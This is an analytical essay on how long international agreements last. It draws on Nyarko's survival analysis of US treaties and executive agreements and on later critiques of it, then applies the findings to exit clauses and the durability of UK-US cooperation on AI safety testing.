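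## What the evidence says about how long agreements last

The agreements described so far lasted anywhere from three months to eighty years, and many are well known because something dramatic happened to them. A fairer estimate of how long agreements last needs a large sample that includes uneventful ones. Researchers have such a sample for binding agreements between the United States and other countries, but nothing comparable for the non-binding memoranda that govern most cooperation on AI safety.

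### Treaties and executive agreements since 1982

American scholars have long disagreed about which form of agreement other countries should trust more. Oona Hathaway argued that treaties are less reliable than executive agreements approved by Congress, because a president can leave a treaty more easily and because many treaties need a further act of Congress before they take effect at home. Lisa Martin argued that treaties are more reliable, because winning two thirds of the Senate is hard and a president who attempts it is probably serious about the promise.

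Nyarko's working paper *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tested these claims by measuring how long agreements lasted, using 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as finished in the year it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list of agreements it considers still valid. About 5% of the agreements, or roughly 400, were treaties. A fifth of all the agreements had ended by the close of the period. The list leaves out agreements kept secret for national security reasons, so the results do not extend to hidden intelligence pacts.

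Nyarko used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It can use agreements that were still in force in 2012, even though nobody yet knew how long they would last. The main version, called a Cox model, has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx).

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement of age t ends, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. x is a feature of the agreement, such as being a treaty, and β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the risk. The baseline risk can change with age in any way, but the model assumes that being a treaty multiplies the risk by the same factor at every age.

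The comparison accounted for the president who signed the agreement, the partner country and 38 subject areas. Some versions also included the share of Senate seats held by the president's party and whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version. They still did when Nyarko removed the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, a rough way to exclude those that presidents had made without Congress.

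Martin's theory implies that the gap is widest when the president has little support in the Senate, because a treaty then takes the most effort. For agreements signed in those conditions, Nyarko estimated β at −1.315, meaning a treaty had about 27% of the yearly risk of ending that a similar executive agreement had. When Senate support was stronger, β was −1.171, or about 31% of the risk. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Nyarko called this evidence preliminary, since every president in the period needed votes from the other party to get a treaty approved.

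### From the headline estimate to a yearly risk

The working paper estimates that an executive agreement concluded in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, against 15% for a comparable treaty. If the risk was the same in each of those 30 years, it was about 2.3% a year for the executive agreement and 0.5% for the treaty. Over eight years, or two full presidential terms, the chance of breakdown would be about 17% for the executive agreement and 4% for the treaty.

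The 50% figure is probably too high, because it appears to be a cumulative hazard, which is a running total of risk over time rather than a probability. The chance that an agreement has ended is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. A hazard of 0.5 therefore gives 39%, and 0.15 gives 14%. These match the 0.4 and 0.14 that Nyarko reports from the survival curves for the same two agreements.

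| Form and reading | Ended by 2012 | Yearly risk | Ended within eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement, as stated | 50% | 2.3% | 17% |
| Executive agreement, if 0.5 is a cumulative hazard | 39% | 1.7% | 12% |
| Treaty, as stated | 15% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Treaty, if 0.15 is a cumulative hazard | 14% | 0.5% | 4% |

On either reading, treaties were much more likely to last. But the constant yearly risk of ending is a simplification. Agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average, while those still in force had already lasted about 17. Endings therefore seem to have been more common in the early years, so the eight-year figures may be somewhat low.

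The estimates also describe one case, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Nyarko chose it because it combines the most common partner, president and subject in the data. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for a defence treaty depends heavily on how long treaties on other subjects lasted. Across the whole sample, about 1.3% of agreements ended each year.

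### Whether a long agreement is a serious one

The *American Journal of International Law* published the study in January 2019 and a set of replies that May. The most damaging reply was *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* by Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies how governments design treaties. Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. Many agreements end because they reach the date the governments chose, and the governments often sign another.

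For example, the United States made four agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods in the 1950s and 1960s. All of them included cotton, but some dropped tobacco and tallow, and the total value rose and fell. Cooperation continued throughout, yet a series like this would count as repeated breakdowns in Nyarko's data.

A fixed term can also allow countries to make a demanding promise. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to keep the price up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement, but the countries kept cooperating. The United States remains in the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. In Koremenos's view, however,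 that convention required less change from the United States than the coffee agreements did.

Koremenos supports the argument with a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to cover subjects where conditions could change unexpectedly. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant.

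Nyarko's partial answer is that a government that doubts its partner may insist on a short term, so the planned length of an agreement can itself be a sign of weak commitment. Fully controlling for planned length would then remove some of the effect Nyarko wanted to measure. But *Treaties in Force* does not show whether a short term reflected distrust or a plan to update the details. Such plans would be common in AI testing. Two institutes that replaced their list of tests every year would look unreliable in these data, even if they had worked together for a decade.

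The law professor Edward Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list does not give the reason an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only an American withdrawal is evidence about US reliability. The list also contains agreements that nobody uses any more, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts".

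Swaine also doubts that presidents choose treaties to reassure foreign governments. The choice could reassure a partner only if the partner knew about it before committing itself. American senators had insisted on Senate involvement in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union and the 2002 nuclear treaty with Russia, which scholars often cite as cases where the partner wanted it. If senators demand a vote mainly on agreements with large and lasting effects, treaties will last longer than other agreements even if the vote itself doesn't make them more durable.

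### What survives the criticism

Neither critic disputes that treaties stay on the State Department's list longer than executive agreements, but it is much less certain that the treaty form causes this. In the published article, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) acknowledges that a causal reading depends on the unverifiable assumption that treaties and executive agreements with the same recorded features do not differ in any other way that affects how long they last.

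Unlike the working paper, the published version tries to separate executive agreements that Congress approved after the president had negotiated them from the far more common kind that Congress authorised in advance, often through a broad older law. According to Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, agreements approved afterwards may last about as long as treaties, while those authorised in advance tend to end sooner. The comparison stops in 2000 and covers few agreements, many of them about trade.

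If the result holds, an ally could get most of the benefit from a specific vote in both houses, without needing a two-thirds majority in the Senate. But a vote can't be relied on to cut the risk for a given AI agreement by two thirds, because Congress probably votes on agreements that have more support to begin with. Authorisation in advance can also work very well, as the 1958 nuclear agreement shows.

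Senate-approved treaties also end. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after 31. A determined president can usually leave an agreement, whichever form a predecessor chose, and the exit clause often determines how quickly.

### The rules on leaving a binding agreement

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets default rules for agreements that bind governments under international law, including what Americans call executive agreements. The United States has not joined the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes three of the Convention's articles on leaving an agreement.

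- Article 54 lets a government leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 deals with treaties that have no exit clause. A government may not leave one unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. If there is such a right, the government must give at least a year's notice.
- Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

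A binding agreement on AI testing without an exit clause would therefore be hard to leave lawfully. Article 62 would seldom help, because a government could hardly claim not to have foreseen rapid progress in AI when that is the usual reason for signing such an agreement. Finke suggests that the article might apply if a country outside an agreement came close to overtaking its members. That also seems doubtful, since negotiators would discuss the possibility beforehand.

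None of these rules apply to a non-binding memorandum such as the UK-US technology deal, whose 180-day notice period is only a statement of intent.

Nyarko notes that 70% of the agreements in Koremenos's full random sample, which covers countries around the world, have withdrawal provisions. Notice periods vary among the treaties that Finke surveys. The New START nuclear treaty required three months' notice and the original START treaty six. The Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two. Both START treaties also required a departing government to declare that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk.

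### Finke's proposal for an agreement to limit AI

Finke recommends that an agreement capping the computing power used to train an AI model run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the members had not agreed on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A single member could leave with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

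Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. Suppose a country that has not signed buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The members would want to be free of the cap before the outsider could use the data centre. The quickest build of such a facility took around four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members behind. Most agreements in a sample of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed had longer notice periods, with four months at the 28th percentile.

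The proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China all sign, so it is a bargain between rivals as well as allies. Each member would be giving up something that another might gain by cheating. In an agreement to share test results, by contrast, the ally that receives the results wants long notice of withdrawal because it needs time to replace them. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months, so four months' notice might guarantee British testers one more model, but it would not give them enough time to train new specialists or build a substitute for American access.

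Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That reasoning applies better to allies. The case for a quick exit depends on a particular emergency, so negotiators who cannot describe that emergency have little reason to allow the exit.

### Does an easy exit help?

Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states may refuse to commit at all if they expect events to change what an agreement is worth to them. A limited term insures them against this risk. The United States probably would not have joined the International Coffee Agreement for an indefinite period, because it disliked cartels and mainly wanted to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War.

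This kind of uncertainty is severe in AI. A government that promises to share its findings on dangerous capabilities cannot know what those findings will be in three years, or whether its partner will still be able to keep them secret. If it could not leave the agreement, it might promise only vague cooperation, as many governments have in the AI articles of trade agreements.

An easy exit also attracts governments that never meant to stay, and it affects how the others behave. In the linkage model, a government that expects the relationship to end soon cares less about future cooperation, so it has more to gain from cheating now. It will also spend less, since few finance ministries would pay for a secure laboratory to handle an ally's model weights if the ally could stop sending them next month.

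The Paris agreement offers some support to both sides. The United States withdrew, rejoined, and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later. Its withdrawal clause made leaving simple, but it may also have helped the agreement survive, because a government that disliked the agreement could leave without trying to destroy it, and a later government could rejoin. An agreement between two allies lacks this advantage, because once one of them leaves, there is no agreement left to rejoin.

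The argument for easy exit is strongest when the work is new and each side can take back what it gives, and weaker when one side has to invest first. Governments can also write an agreement that lets officials replace the list of tests every year but requires a year's notice to end the exchange.

A fixed-term agreement can lapse simply because a minister is distracted, whereas one with no end date and a notice period continues until somebody decides to end it. Koremenos's examples involved goods that several governments badly wanted to keep trading, so they had strong reason to renegotiate. AI testing rarely gets that much attention from ministers, so an agreement that continues automatically is safer.

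### Agreements without legal force

A growing share of the United States' important agreements are non-binding. The American law professors Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway have compiled databases of more than three thousand non-binding agreements, from joint statements by leaders to formal memoranda between agencies. For a long time no office in Washington had to collect these agreements or report them to Congress, so nobody knew how many there were.

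Since September 2023, US law has required the State Department to send Congress the more important non-binding instruments and publish them. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if senior members of the foreign affairs committees ask for it. The law exempts instruments that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies make under their own authority. A technology deal signed during a state visit would probably qualify, but a narrow memorandum between two testing institutes might not. A memorandum between the Pentagon and a foreign defence ministry could remain unpublished because of the exemption.

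Even complete reports would not show how long non-binding agreements last. The 2023 law was meant to reveal what officials had agreed, and does not require them to report when they stop acting on it. Many memoranda have no end date. Officials can let one lapse by not arranging the next meeting, as seems to have happened to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, and no announcement follows. Researchers would have to judge when each agreement ended.

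Famous cases are a poor guide to how long agreements usually last. President Trump abandoned the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Cohen describes as non-binding, less than three years after the parties concluded it, but that deal was bitterly controversial in Washington from the start. A less contentious agreement, such as an exchange between two weather services, might last for decades without anyone writing about it.

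The AI memoranda are also too new to provide much evidence. Suppose five of them had each run for two years and none had ended. If the risk of an agreement ending in a given year were 2%, close to Nyarko's rate for executive agreements, the chance of that record would be 82% (0.98¹⁰). If the risk were 10%, the chance would still be 35%, so the record would be only slight evidence for the lower figure.

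### Termination, suspension and silence

Cooperation can fail in three ways, and the available data cover only one of them. A party may formally terminate the agreement. It may suspend the agreement, which leaves the text in place and allows, or even promises, a return. Or the work may stop while the agreement remains in force.

| Failure | Example | Would *Treaties in Force* show it? |
|---|---|---|
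| Termination | The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 | Yes, though without the reason |
| Suspension | Russia suspends its participation in New START in 2023 | No, the treaty stays on the list |
| Text in force, work stopped | American help with nuclear weapons shrinks in the 1960s under the 1958 agreement | No |

The list also records endings that are not failures, such as the replacement of an old agreement by a better one, so it both overcounts and undercounts failures, as Swaine observes. Nyarko responds to part of this criticism in a footnote, arguing that whether governments still rely on an agreement is a subjective judgement and that there is no clear reason to think treaties fall out of use at a different rate from executive agreements. That is a fair defence of comparing the two forms, but it does not make either figure a good estimate of how long the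 work continued.

The third failure, in which countries don't comply with an agreement that is still in force, may be very common. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris agreement had submitted climate plans that were due in February, according to Finke. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which remained in force throughout.

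Hidden failures also reduce the practical value of a stronger legal form. If an executive agreement has a 1.7% risk of ending each year and a treaty has a 0.5% risk, the agreement has an 87% chance of lasting eight years and the treaty has a 96% chance. If there is also a 10% chance each year, a number invented for illustration, that the work stops while the text stays in force, the chance that the work lasts eight years is about 38% under the executive agreement and 41% under the treaty. The treaty's advantage falls from nine percentage points to about four.

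AI safety cooperation has already failed in two ways that a count of terminated agreements would miss. The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain without using the exit clause. AISI also lost early access to American models in 2026, while the 2024 memorandum between the two governments stayed in place.

Governments could make the third failure visible without revealing secrets by publishing yearly totals of joint tests, exchanged reports and seconded staff. Britain has published such totals for its nuclear working group meetings with the United States.
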